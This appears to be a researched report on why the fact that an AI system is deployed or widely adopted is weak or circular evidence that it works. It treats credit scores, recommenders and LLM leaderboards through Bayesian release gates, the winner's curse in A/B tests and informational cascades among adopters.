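# Deployment as Evidence of Validation: When Trust in Released AI Systems Is Circular

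## Why being in use is taken as a sign that a system works

People tend to trust an AI system that many others already use. Buyers, users and sometimes regulators reason that somebody must have checked it before release, and that a badly faulty system would not have lasted. This reasoning is often sensible, but it fails when the people who released the system had little evidence that it worked and others then cite its use as evidence that it does.

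Credit scoring is one example. FICO is the American company whose scores most large lenders use to judge how likely a borrower is to repay. On a page defending its claim that the newer FICO Score 10T is its most powerful score ever, FICO says lenders could expand mortgage approvals by 5% without taking on more risk. It then adds that a federal regulator had announced the score's approval and that several top lenders had signed up. By July 2026, FICO counted more than 70 mortgage lenders and linked their enrolment to demand for "the industry's most predictive credit score" (FICO, 2026).

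These supports differ a good deal in weight. Lenders can check the 5% figure against past loans. For the approval, a federal rule in the eCFR, the online code of US regulations, sets out a validation process that includes an assessment of the score itself. The sign-ups are weaker because they are evidence only that lenders want the score, and they carry no information about which borrowers repaid. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, expect their first 10T loans only in December 2027, according to *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026), so in July 2026 the 70 lenders had not yet sold any 10T loans to those two companies.

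### Terms

Deployment means putting a system into use where its outputs affect real people or decisions. Validation means showing with evidence that the system does its intended job for the people and conditions it will encounter. The release gate between validation and deployment is the set of tests and judgements used to decide whether a candidate system goes into use. Outsiders see only that the product was released, so they can't tell whether the gate was strict or lax.

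A system in use may not have been validated first. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for large American banks, "generally" calls for validation before a model's first use but allows exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. It advises a bank that makes such an exception to tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and to restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The guidance is not binding and does not cover generative AI.

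Offline evaluation means scoring a system on stored data, without showing its outputs to users. It dominates academic work on recommenders, as *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes, partly because few academics can experiment on a live platform. An A/B test randomly assigns live users to one of two versions of a product, so a difference between the groups that is too large for chance to explain must come from the versions themselves.

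A holdout group consists of users or cases that the operator keeps off a system to measure the system's effect. *COTTI* (2026) describes a recommender for sales promotions that was rolled out without one. Its developers ran an A/B test on a quarter of live traffic for the first ten days of December 2025 and measured a 3.14% rise in conversion rate. On December 12 they gave the new model all the traffic. Nobody remained on the old version, and the paper concedes that full rollout "supplies no concurrent control". Good sales figures after that date might be due to the model, the season or the promotions, and it is impossible to tell which from the figures alone.

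### How three kinds of product reach their users

A recommender chooses which posts, videos, goods or jobs to show each person. Live experiments on recommenders can take weeks and need millions of users to detect small effects, so companies use what *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) calls a funnel: offline estimates, which need no live users, remove most candidates, and the few that remain go to an A/B test. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes the full process at DASHEN, a gaming-community app run by the Chinese company NetEase. Engineers there choose which candidates reach live users, and a meeting called Launch Review decides on full release. It weighs offline results, online effects, technical readiness and "guardrails", which are measures a candidate must not worsen, however well it does on others. Several months of logs held 1,586 completed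 evaluations, while nine Launch Reviews documented gains with live users. Checking can continue after release. The job-search service in *SAGE* (2026) scores the relevance of its results every day, since quality can fall before engagement does. The developer relies most on a recommender's release, because it measures the next candidate against the version now running, while users see little beyond their feed.

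A credit score begins with a definition of failure, often a payment 90 days late within a fixed period. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin (2026) describes the usual next steps. Developers clean the records of past borrowers, cut hundreds of variables to a shortlist, sort each variable into bands and fit a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns the bands into a probability of default. They test the model on records they had set aside, convert it into points and submit it for approval and later monitoring. In Poretschkin's worked example, built from 150,000 public records, every extra 20 points doubles the odds that a borrower will not default. A mostly automated version and a hand-built one both scored about 0.85 for ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In ordinary lending, though, repayment records cover only people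 who received loans. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual from the US bank deposit insurer, describes scores as simplifications that are approximations at best.

Releasing a mortgage score can take years. FICO 10T is going through tests on historical data, a pilot, a limited rollout and then broad use. Lenders, mortgage insurers, brokers and borrowers all adjust to the outcome, and they may have to adjust to rival scores too. The journalist Once quotes a mortgage executive describing borrowers who have, say, a 642 from FICO and a 708 from its competitor VantageScore, a gap large enough to change the loan's price. Lenders use both companies' scores, so being in use doesn't show which one describes the borrower better.

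Products built on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, follow a less settled route. A developer trains the model, tunes it towards answers that people rate highly and tests it. The same company or another then adds instructions, filters and tools such as web search. For agentic systems, which plan and act on their own using such tools, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds fewer established technical practices in testing and deployment than at other stages. Open-ended tasks are hard to sample, and new behaviour can emerge over many steps or between agents. The survey *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) adds that the literature explains how to build and score agents but is not organised around what evidence would justify trusting one in deployment.

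Even a good test can stop applying when the system changes. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) points out that identical code running on a different model version no longer behaves as the tested system did. Problems can also surface soon after release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model days after the update had passed the company's tests. Users and the businesses that build on a model nonetheless tend to treat the developer's release as validation. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that the provider supply evidence of what the system can do and where it fails, and that whoever deploys the system justify its use locally. Under this division, a hospital or a bank could not justify its use of a system by citing the developer's release.

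### The functionality assumption

Michigan once ran a system called MiDAS that falsely flagged more than 20,000 unemployment claims as fraud. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that scholars and policymakers are too quick to ask whether AI systems treat groups fairly or can explain their decisions, without first asking whether they work at all. They called this the functionality assumption.

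They found this assumption among critics of AI as well as its promoters. Audits of hiring tools, for instance, concentrated on whether protected groups passed at a high enough rate and rarely mentioned whether the tool could pick good employees. Some methods for making a model fairer preserved its ranking of people, which makes sense only if the ranking was already right. On their reading, the US standards agency NIST sought to define trustworthiness largely by how willing people were to use a system, which comes close to judging a system by whether it is used. They noted exceptions, including the Food and Drug Administration's guidelines on medical software and the draft of the EU's AI Act.

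To show that the assumption fails, Raji and colleagues used a repository of AI incidents and controversies crowdsourced from journalism professionals. From more than 800 cases they kept 283, dating from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology was billed as AI, machine learning or data-driven and the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. They tagged each case by cause, compared and merged their tags over several rounds until they had four classes, and illustrated these with known cases from the press and the research literature.

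*Impossible tasks* are tasks at which no system could succeed. Some have no basis, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others lack the data they would need. Predictive policing, for example, requires an accurate record of when and where crimes occur, which police records don't provide. The paper acknowledges that arguments of this kind can rest on disputed claims.

*Engineering failures* come from how people designed, built or tested the system. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams taken by foreign students in Britain, and classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office lacked the expertise to validate the results but began cancelling visas anyway. The case closest to this report's subject is a model from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before outside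 researchers tested it and found that its risk estimates generalized poorly to other hospitals.

*Deployment failures* appear only once a system is in use. Police in Las Vegas ran almost half of one year's facial recognition searches on unsuitable images. *Communication failures* are faults in what sellers tell buyers. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face-matching service on members of Congress, the service wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%, although its promotion had used 80% or 85%.

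Some of the paper's remarks on what AI could do were written before ChatGPT, and later models have made them out of date. It called worry about losing control of highly intelligent systems "extremely premature", and it said that people concerned about machine-written misinformation were ignoring how limited language models were. The point about checking does not depend on these remarks, because a far more capable system can still be used for a job nobody tested it for.

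A harder question is how much 283 cases can prove. The paper opens with the sentence "Deployed AI systems often do not work", and its method cannot support the word "often". Every case is in the set because something went wrong; systems that worked quietly are absent, and so are failures that no journalist noticed. Nor is 283 out of 800 a failure rate, since both numbers count controversies. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate the three quantities that any such count mixes together. In simplified form:

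reported cases = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

A tool with a million uses that does harm once in 10,000 uses causes 100 harms. So does a tool with 100 million uses that does harm once in a million. If the press reports one harm in a hundred, each tool adds one case to the repository, though the first is a hundred times more dangerous per use. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the same point about self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, since driving more miles creates more chances of a reportable crash.

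The share of incidents that gets reported also varies. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the similar AI Incident Database, warns that media coverage favours the surprising and the controversial, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Entries also differ in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched for entries about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of cases behind those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because some of the later entries covered many people.

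One sepsis model is enough to refute the claim that a deployed system must work, but the collection's 283 failures do not refute the claim that deployed systems usually work, because they are drawn from an unknown total. The cases do undermine the habit of not asking whether a deployed system works, and that habit has lasted. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) contrasts AI governance with an aviation software standard under which approval lapses unless someone argues that it is still valid. In AI, according to the paper, "deployment is assumed valid until something goes wrong".

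### Three circles

Trusting a deployed system may be reasonable. The trust becomes circular when the evidence that the system works depends on the fact that it was deployed, which can happen in three ways.

In the release circle, people cite the release as proof of testing:

1. The developer released the system, so it must have passed adequate tests.
2. The tests must have been adequate, because the developer was willing to release the system on the strength of them.
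3. Therefore the system works.

Each premise relies on the other for support, and neither rests on a test result. The first can also be false. Raji and colleagues mention that a facial recognition programme at New York's transit authority went ahead after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

In the adopter circle, users of a system cite one another:

1. Lender A uses a score because lender B uses it, and A supposes that B checked.
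2. Lender B uses the score because lender A uses it, and B supposes that A checked.
3. Therefore two lenders have checked the score and found it sound.

In real cases, adopters seldom rely on one another in a closed circle. More often they form a long chain in which each points to the next, and the one at the end hasn't checked the system. One thorough check in the chain would justify the inference, but it would still be only one check, however many adopters relied on it. FICO writes that more than 90% of top lenders use its scores, but that figure doesn't show how many of them tested the scores. Buyers may rely on others because a vendor can withhold the code, data and methods they would want to examine, but the Federal Reserve still expects banks to validate the models they buy. Adoption can even coexist with doubt. In Kenya, *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026) found that banks and new digital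 lenders relied heavily on credit bureau scores despite concerns about the quality and completeness of the bureaus' data.

The data circle arises when developers score a system on data that the system shaped:

1. A recommender shows people the items it expects them to like, and the platform stores their clicks.
2. Measured against the stored clicks, the recommender's predictions are accurate.
3. Therefore the recommender knows what people like.

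People could click only on items the recommender showed them, so the second premise supports the conclusion only if the recommender had already chosen the right items, which is the point in question. A lender has the same problem when it judges a score by the repayments of borrowers approved on the basis of that score. Asking to see the test report can expose the release circle and the adopter circle, because there may be no report, but it does not expose the data circle, where the report exists and every number in it may be correct.

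## What a decision to release tells an outsider

An outsider who sees only that a company released a product has to guess how often the company's release gate lets a bad system through. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, shows how much depends on that guess. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

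The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that a candidate system is adequate for its intended job, and the evidence is its release. So the ratio is the share of adequate candidates that pass the gate, divided by the share of inadequate candidates that pass it.

Suppose 30% of candidates are adequate, and a lax gate passes 95% of the adequate ones and 80% of the inadequate ones. The gate's likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so release raises the odds that a candidate is adequate from about 0.43 to 0.51. Out of 1,000 candidates, the gate releases 285 of the 300 adequate ones and 560 of the 700 inadequate ones, so about 34% of the 845 released products are adequate. Learning that a product passed this gate therefore raises an outsider's estimate that it is adequate by about four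 percentage points.

If the gate instead passes only 20% of inadequate candidates, the likelihood ratio rises to 4.75 and the probability that a released product is adequate rises to about 67%. Both gates pass adequate candidates at the same rate, so the improvement comes entirely from passing fewer inadequate ones. Even with the stricter gate, about a third of released products are inadequate, because most candidates were inadequate.

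The starting figure of 30% may be too high. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) expect most challengers to have no effect when a company has already optimised its current version. If only 10% of candidates are real improvements, a candidate that passes the strict gate has about a 35% probability of being one, roughly the same as with the lax gate and a starting figure of 30%.

An outsider usually knows none of these three percentages. Someone who reasons by the release circle assumes, without knowing them, that the likelihood ratio is high. A sound estimate of the ratio has to be based on facts about the gate.

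### What makes a gate informative

One such fact is the share of candidates the developer rejects. If it releases a share r of its candidates, release can multiply the probability of adequacy by at most 1/r. Release by a developer that has never cancelled a launch is therefore no evidence of adequacy. The lax gate above releases 84.5% of candidates, so even if it rejected only bad ones, release could raise the probability of adequacy from 30% to only 35.5%.

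Rejecting many candidates does not by itself make a decision to release informative. A developer that chose its releases by lottery would reject plenty of candidates, but its decision to release one would still have a likelihood ratio of 1. The funnels that recommender teams use remove most candidates because they score badly on measures the company picked, so passing one is evidence about clicks or purchases, and much weaker evidence about whether the feed is good for anyone.

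Outside testers can help because they don't earn anything from the launch. Suppose an outside laboratory checks everything that gets through the lax gate, passes all the adequate candidates and catches three-quarters of the inadequate ones. Only 20% of inadequate candidates survive both checks, so the lax gate and the laboratory together work as well as the strict gate. This works only if the laboratory looks for faults that the developer's tests miss, since rerunning the same tests would pass the same candidates. It also fails if the developer can keep trying laboratories until one approves.

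A release can be informative even when no outsider has seen a test, because failures may cost the releaser money. This is the best argument for trusting released products. Suppose a seller earns $20 on each unit and offers a warranty that pays $100 for each one that fails. If 2% of units fail when the product is adequate and 40% when it is inadequate, the seller expects to make $18 a unit on an adequate product after warranty payments and lose $20 a unit on an inadequate one. A seller who knows which product it has will offer the warranty only on the adequate one, so a buyer can learn something from the warranty alone. Economists call this a costly signal. It works only if the cost is higher for bad products than for good ones. An expensive launch party costs the same for both, so it is poor evidence unless the seller needs repeat customers to recover the expense.

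Legal liability acts like a warranty, making a company pay if its product causes harm. A bad product can also damage the company's reputation and reduce future sales of everything it makes. People who buy a kettle from an established manufacturer without reading a safety report are relying on these incentives, and they are usually right to. For the same reason, a big software company's decision to put its name on a model deserves some weight.

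A decision to release is weaker evidence when the releaser doesn't bear the consequences of failures. If only one failure in ten leads to a payment in the warranty example, the seller of the inadequate product expects to pay $4 a unit and keep $16, so the seller releases it. Many AI failures have little consequence for the releaser. People who were never shown a suitable job advert don't know they missed it, and rejected loan applicants can't show that they would have repaid. When Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly flagged unemployment claims as fraud, the claimants bore the losses first. A start-up that expects to run out of money in two months also has little to lose from a lawsuit in two years.

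A release also can't give outsiders information that the developer lacks. OpenAI had a lot of reputation at stake when it released a GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew. Liability and reputation give a developer a reason to look for faults, but they don't ensure that it finds them. They are most convincing as evidence when a product's failures are quick, visible and easy to trace, and its maker has sold similar products long enough to know how they fail.

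### The winner's curse

The decision to release also distorts the figures developers often publish with it, such as a rise in sales. Developers release the versions that did well in tests, and some of those did well partly by luck, so the published figures tend to be too high. This overestimate is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be whoever most overvalued the prize.

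The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let a new version have a true effect m. An A/B test gives an estimate that follows a normal distribution around m with standard error s, the typical size of the chance error. The company ships the version only if the estimate exceeds a cutoff c. Among versions that ship:

expected estimate = m + s · φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (c − m) / s

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the right of z, which is the chance that the version ships. The formula holds because the estimate equals m plus s times a standard normal error, and the version ships only when that error is larger than z. The average of the errors above z is φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)), which is always positive, so the estimate for a shipped version is too high on average whatever the true effect.

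If the true effect is 0.2% and the standard error is 0.3%, the usual bar for statistical significance, 1.96 standard errors, puts the cutoff at 0.588%. The cutoff is then z = 1.29 standard errors above the true effect, φ(z) is 0.173 and the chance of shipping is 0.098. The ratio of φ(z) to that chance is 1.76, so the expected estimate for a shipped version is 0.2% + 0.3% × 1.76, or about 0.73%. On average, shipped versions therefore show over three times their true effect. A version with an accurate estimate of 0.2% would have missed the cutoff and not shipped.

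Adding users reduces the standard error, which reduces the exaggeration. In the next table, the true effect is still 0.2% and the cutoff is still 1.96 standard errors.

| Users in the test | Standard error | Cutoff | Chance of shipping | Average estimate if shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 0.300% | 0.588% | 10% | 0.73% |
| 4 times as many | 0.150% | 0.294% | 27% | 0.39% |
| 16 times as many | 0.075% | 0.147% | 76% | 0.23% |

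A version with no effect would pass the original test 2.5% of the time, and when it passed, it would show an average gain of 0.70%. So a reported 0.7% gain from a test this small hardly helps a reader distinguish a useless change from one that adds 0.2%. The release is more informative than the reported gain, because a version that adds 0.2% ships about four times as often as one with no effect.

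Harmful changes can also look good. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, consider a change that does damage equal to one standard error, at a company that accepts any change with a positive measured result. Among the accepted cases, the measurement error averages 1.53 standard errors, so the company sees an average gain of about half a standard error from a change that actually causes a loss of one.

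The bias shows up in real experiments. Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, took 1,026 experiments run by one product team and randomly split each experiment's users in half. They used one half to select the 168 experiments with a reasonably strong result (a p-value below 0.1). In the other half, the effects of those experiments were generally closer to zero. The shrinkage was greater in experiments with fewer than twenty million users, while the largest effects shrank little.

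A stricter check is to run the experiment again. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* for four popular web design ideas: rounded buttons, faster pages, changes to the coupon code field, and a "sticky" button that stays in view as the user scrolls. They ran eight tests with a median of 2.4 million users. In all eight, the effect was substantially smaller than previously reported. Two effects were statistically significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction.

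Kohavi and his co-authors think the most likely explanation is that many of the original experiments were too small, though they acknowledge that some of the ideas may work better in other conditions. Eight tests of well-publicised claims can't show how inflated the average A/B test result is. Measuring what companies care about is also hard. Even with millions of users, the tests lacked the power to detect changes in revenue or purchases in a practical length of time, so the researchers had to use substitutes such as clicks.

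These were tests of web pages, but AI systems often have to pass the same kind of test before release. Before the full rollout of COTTI, a promotions recommender, its developers measured a rise in conversions. That figure could be biased in the same way, and they had no later figure to check it against because there was no holdout group. The size of any bias depends on the standard error.

### Correcting the published figure

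Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, used work from Airbnb to bring the problem to the attention of companies that run online experiments. Their method estimates the expected bias and subtracts it. Deng and colleagues explain that it corrects the total estimated effect of a group of launched features but cannot be applied to each feature on its own. This makes it useful to a company that wants to know what a year of launches achieved, but less useful to someone asking about a single product.

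Later methods mostly use shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards what similar changes have achieved in the past:

corrected estimate = w × measured effect + (1 − w) × average past effect, where w = σ² / (σ² + s²)

Here σ is the spread of true effects across past changes. If true effects vary a lot and the test is precise, w is close to 1 and the estimate stays close to the measured effect. If the test is noisy, w is small. Suppose past changes averaged zero with a spread of 0.2%. For the test with a standard error of 0.3%, w is 0.31, so a measured gain of 0.73% gives an estimate of 0.22%.

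In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler applied this correction to features that met a standard launch rule in Amazon's A/B tests in 2023. With the total uncorrected effect scaled to 1, the corrected total was 0.413, so nearly 60% of the apparent benefit disappeared. The size of the reduction varied between teams. One product group's contribution fell from 0.030 to 0.006 and another's from 0.073 to 0.042, so a company that set budgets by uncorrected results would give the first group too much.

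Amazon did not rerun the features, so the accuracy of the 0.413 depends on Kessler's assumptions that true effects follow a normal distribution, that the tests don't interfere with one another and that every team used the same launch rule. In simulations, the correction did worse than the uncorrected figures only when the company had underestimated the variance of true effects more than fourfold.

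Meta has better evidence, because it tested some changes twice. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) uses 167 experiments that the company later repeated on a fresh sample, and compares how well each method predicted the repeat result from the original test. The average error, in thousandths, was 1.280 for the uncorrected estimates, 1.121 for shrinkage of the kind Kessler used and 1.012 for the paper's hybrid method, which is 21% lower than the uncorrected figure. The repeats also contain chance errors, so no method could have reduced the average error to zero.

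The hybrid method shrinks large effects less than uniform shrinkage does. Uniform shrinkage reduces every estimate by the same fraction, so it understates real breakthroughs. With the numbers used above, a measured gain of 3% is ten standard errors from zero and can't plausibly be luck, yet uniform shrinkage cuts it to 0.9%. The hybrid formula leaves it at about 2.9%. However, the hybrid corrects ordinary results less strongly, reducing 0.73% to 0.45%, while uniform shrinkage reduces it to 0.22%.

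Neither kind of shrinkage uses the launch cutoff, even though the cutoff caused the problem, because a Bayesian estimate starts from the result the test gave. Every change that measured exactly 0.73% beat the cutoff of 0.588%, so the launch rule removed none of them, and their average true effect is the same as it would have been with no rule. Someone who already knows the estimate was 0.73% learns nothing more from hearing that it exceeded 0.588%. In the algebra, the probability of selection appears in both the top and the bottom of Bayes' rule and cancels.

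This argument requires an accurate distribution of past effects, including failures. Anyone who uses only published successes will start with too high an expected effect and shrink new estimates too little. The argument also holds only when each result belongs to a different change, drawn from the same pool as the earlier ones. Mudd and colleagues give a counterexample in which a company tests one change to a recommender several times and estimates its effect using only the tests that passed. The missing results measured the same change, and the chance of passing depends on the effect the company is trying to estimate, so the selection no longer cancels out. The argument can also fail when the launch decision depends on clicks and revenue but the analysis includes only revenue.

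A company can be right to launch a product even if it overestimates how much better the product is. Berman and colleagues separate the error in the estimate from the loss caused by a bad choice. Suppose version A has a true conversion rate of 5.0% and version B of 5.2%, but the test shows 5.6% for A and 5.3% for B, so the company ships A. Its estimate is 0.6 points above A's true rate, but choosing A over B lowers the conversion rate by only 0.2 points. In their simulations, picking the version with the highest uncorrected result was the best way to keep that loss small. No single correction was best at everything, and some made the estimates so variable that a manager could no longer tell whether to switch. The error in the estimate matters more to an outsider, who often has only the published figure to go on.

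### Picking the best of many

Developers of language models often have dozens of variants to choose from, and the winner's curse grows with the number. If the variants are equally good and their test errors are independent, the top score overstates the winner's true performance by about 0.56 standard errors with two variants, 1.54 with ten and 2.25 with fifty. A longer test reduces the overstatement by reducing the standard error.

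Much of the argument about this has centered on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish the score of only one. It identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

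To see what this could do to a score, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The paper gives two different results for the researchers' simulations, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

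LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had picked arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the effect at around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. It also noted that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. A technical note in LMArena's defence, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the simulation mixed up real differences in quality between variants with luck. It argued that a benchmark is meant to find the best variant, so only the part of the gain due to luck is a bias.

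LMArena is right about the simulation, and identical models should have overlapping margins. But the same margins also show that luck alone can move a model past several rivals. Each copy's score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high, which is twice LMArena's figure but well below either simulated figure. More votes would reduce this error. Both sides had an interest in the result, since many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard.

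As a remedy, LMArena said that when a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. New votes correct for luck because they weren't used to choose which variant to release. But they don't help if the model on the leaderboard is not the one people get. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces on a software blog, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry. A high score for the customised version was weak evidence about the model that other companies could download and build on.

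Willison also thought LMArena had missed the most interesting point, the unpublished scores. LMArena's policy was to publish a score only for the model a company releases. This stops a company from advertising the score of a model it kept back, but it can still release whichever variant scored highest and say nothing about the rest.

A top score can be inflated even if no one hides anything. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks whose leaderboard then listed 173 models. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each sample and measured how far the winner's score exceeded that model's score on the full set. Scaling this gap up to 500 tasks, they estimated that the two leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The record had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those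 rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Thirteen models scored too close together for the benchmark to separate them.

Across 14 benchmarks, the top score was inflated by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points. In a test of the correction method, the winner was chosen on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored on the other half. The correction cut the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. Private benchmarks have the same problem, because it comes from the limited number of tasks. A buyer who picks the top model on a leaderboard probably gets a good one, but has little reason to pay extra for a lead of half a point.

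The inflation gets much worse when developers keep reusing the same small test. Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping any rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of questions. They measured real progress on 600 other questions. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were actual improvements. When the fixed set had 16 questions, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than on the other 600. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Most of the models were small, but a newer one showed the same pattern, as did two existing tools for optimising instructions.

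Testing on 64 questions that the process had never used was enough to remove the bias on average, although a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar separation, with one set of questions for tuning and another for reporting. In its experiments, this sometimes changed whether a tuned system appeared better than the default.

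Retesting also makes a pass weaker evidence that a product is adequate. The strict gate passes 95% of adequate candidates and 20% of inadequate ones. If the developer can resubmit a failed candidate without fixing it, and each attempt is independent, the results are as follows.

| Attempts allowed | Adequate candidates that pass | Inadequate candidates that pass | Probability that a released product is adequate |
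|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 67% |
| 3 | over 99% | 49% | 47% |
| 5 | over 99% | 67% | 39% |
| 10 | over 99% | 89% | 32% |

An outsider learns less from the strict gate after ten attempts than from the lax gate after one. Real retests often share questions, so their results tend to repeat, and the evidence would weaken more slowly with each attempt. The outsider still needs to know how many attempts there were. Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to permanently publish the score of every submitted variant, which would let readers count the attempts. LMArena replied that it had always published results only for publicly available models.

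## Trusting a system because others already use it

A hospital choosing software can get evidence from its own tests and from what other hospitals chose. Two economics papers from 1992 showed that when every buyer sensibly weighs both, they may soon start copying earlier buyers regardless of their own test results. After that, new adoptions add no further evidence about the software.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates the problem with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. All 100 diners know there is a 51% chance that A is better and a 49% chance that B is. Each also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's hint favours B, but it is cancelled by the hint the first person must have had, so the second person relies on the shared odds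 and also goes to A. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice, because the second would have gone to A with either hint, and so chooses A for the same reason. All 100 people eat at A, although their combined hints make it practically certain that B is better.

### The first three adopters

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named this pattern an informational cascade. A cascade begins when a person does best to copy earlier choices regardless of any private information. In the paper's simplest model, applied here to hospitals, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Each hospital in turn runs a private test that gives the right answer two times in three. It can see whether earlier hospitals adopted the product, but not their test results.

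1. The first hospital has only its own test, so it adopts if the result is favourable. Anyone watching can infer the result from the choice.
2. Suppose the first hospital adopted. If the second hospital's test is favourable, it adopts too. If the test is unfavourable, the two results cancel, and the hospital tosses a coin.
3. Suppose both adopted. The third hospital knows that the first had a favourable result and that the second had either a favourable result or a lucky coin. A good product leads to two adoptions with probability 5/9 and a bad one with probability 2/9, so the two adoptions favour "good" by 2.5 to 1. An unfavourable test of its own counts 2 to 1 the other way. The balance is still 1.25 to 1 in favour, and the third hospital adopts against its own test.

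The third hospital would have adopted the system whichever result it got, so the fourth learns nothing from that choice. The fourth and every later hospital face the same calculation.

Rejections can start a cascade against a good product in the same way. If the first two hospitals disagree, their choices cancel and the third starts afresh. With a good product, the first two both adopt with probability 5/9, both reject with probability 2/9 and split with probability 2/9. Each new pair after a split faces the same odds, so cascades settle on the right choice five times for every two times they settle on the wrong one. The chance of a wrong cascade is therefore 2/7, or about 29%. For tests that are right with probability p, the general formula is:

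probability of a wrong cascade = (1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

Even if hospitals had better tests, each right 90% of the time, about 6% of cascades would still be wrong. A hospital relying only on its own test would be wrong 10% of the time, so a long line of adopters is only slightly more reliable than one hospital's test.

### Why a hundred adopters can carry the evidence of two

The third hospital's odds stay at 2.5 to 1 however many hospitals follow. An outsider who sees a hundred adoptions in a row learns only what the first two hospitals' choices revealed. The next table compares this with other evidence, assuming each test is right two times in three.

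| What the outsider sees | Likelihood ratio | Probability the product is good, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One favourable test result | 2 | 67% |
| Two favourable test results | 4 | 80% |
| 100 adoptions in a row, with no test results | 2.5 | 71% |
| 100 test results, of which 67 are favourable | about 17 billion | almost 100% |

The hundred adoptions are a little weaker as evidence than two favourable results because the second hospital may have adopted on a coin toss. If three hospitals tested the product separately and went with the majority, they would be right 74% of the time, more often than a cascade of any length.

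Everyone in the model chooses sensibly. The third hospital is more likely to choose correctly by copying than by following its own test. But its copying harms later buyers, who never learn what its test showed. Banerjee calls this harm a "herd externality" and finds that people might all agree in advance to keep the first few from seeing one another's choices.

A cascade rests on little evidence, so a little more can end it. Suppose an outside laboratory publishes one unfavourable test, no more reliable than any hospital's. The evidence for the product falls from 2.5:1 to 1.25:1. A hospital whose own test is unfavourable will now reject the product, so hospitals' choices reveal their test results again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasional public tests when each test is right 75% of the time. Without public tests, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade with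 probability 0.81. The probability rises to 0.86 with an average of one public result per 1,000 people, and to 0.98 with ten.

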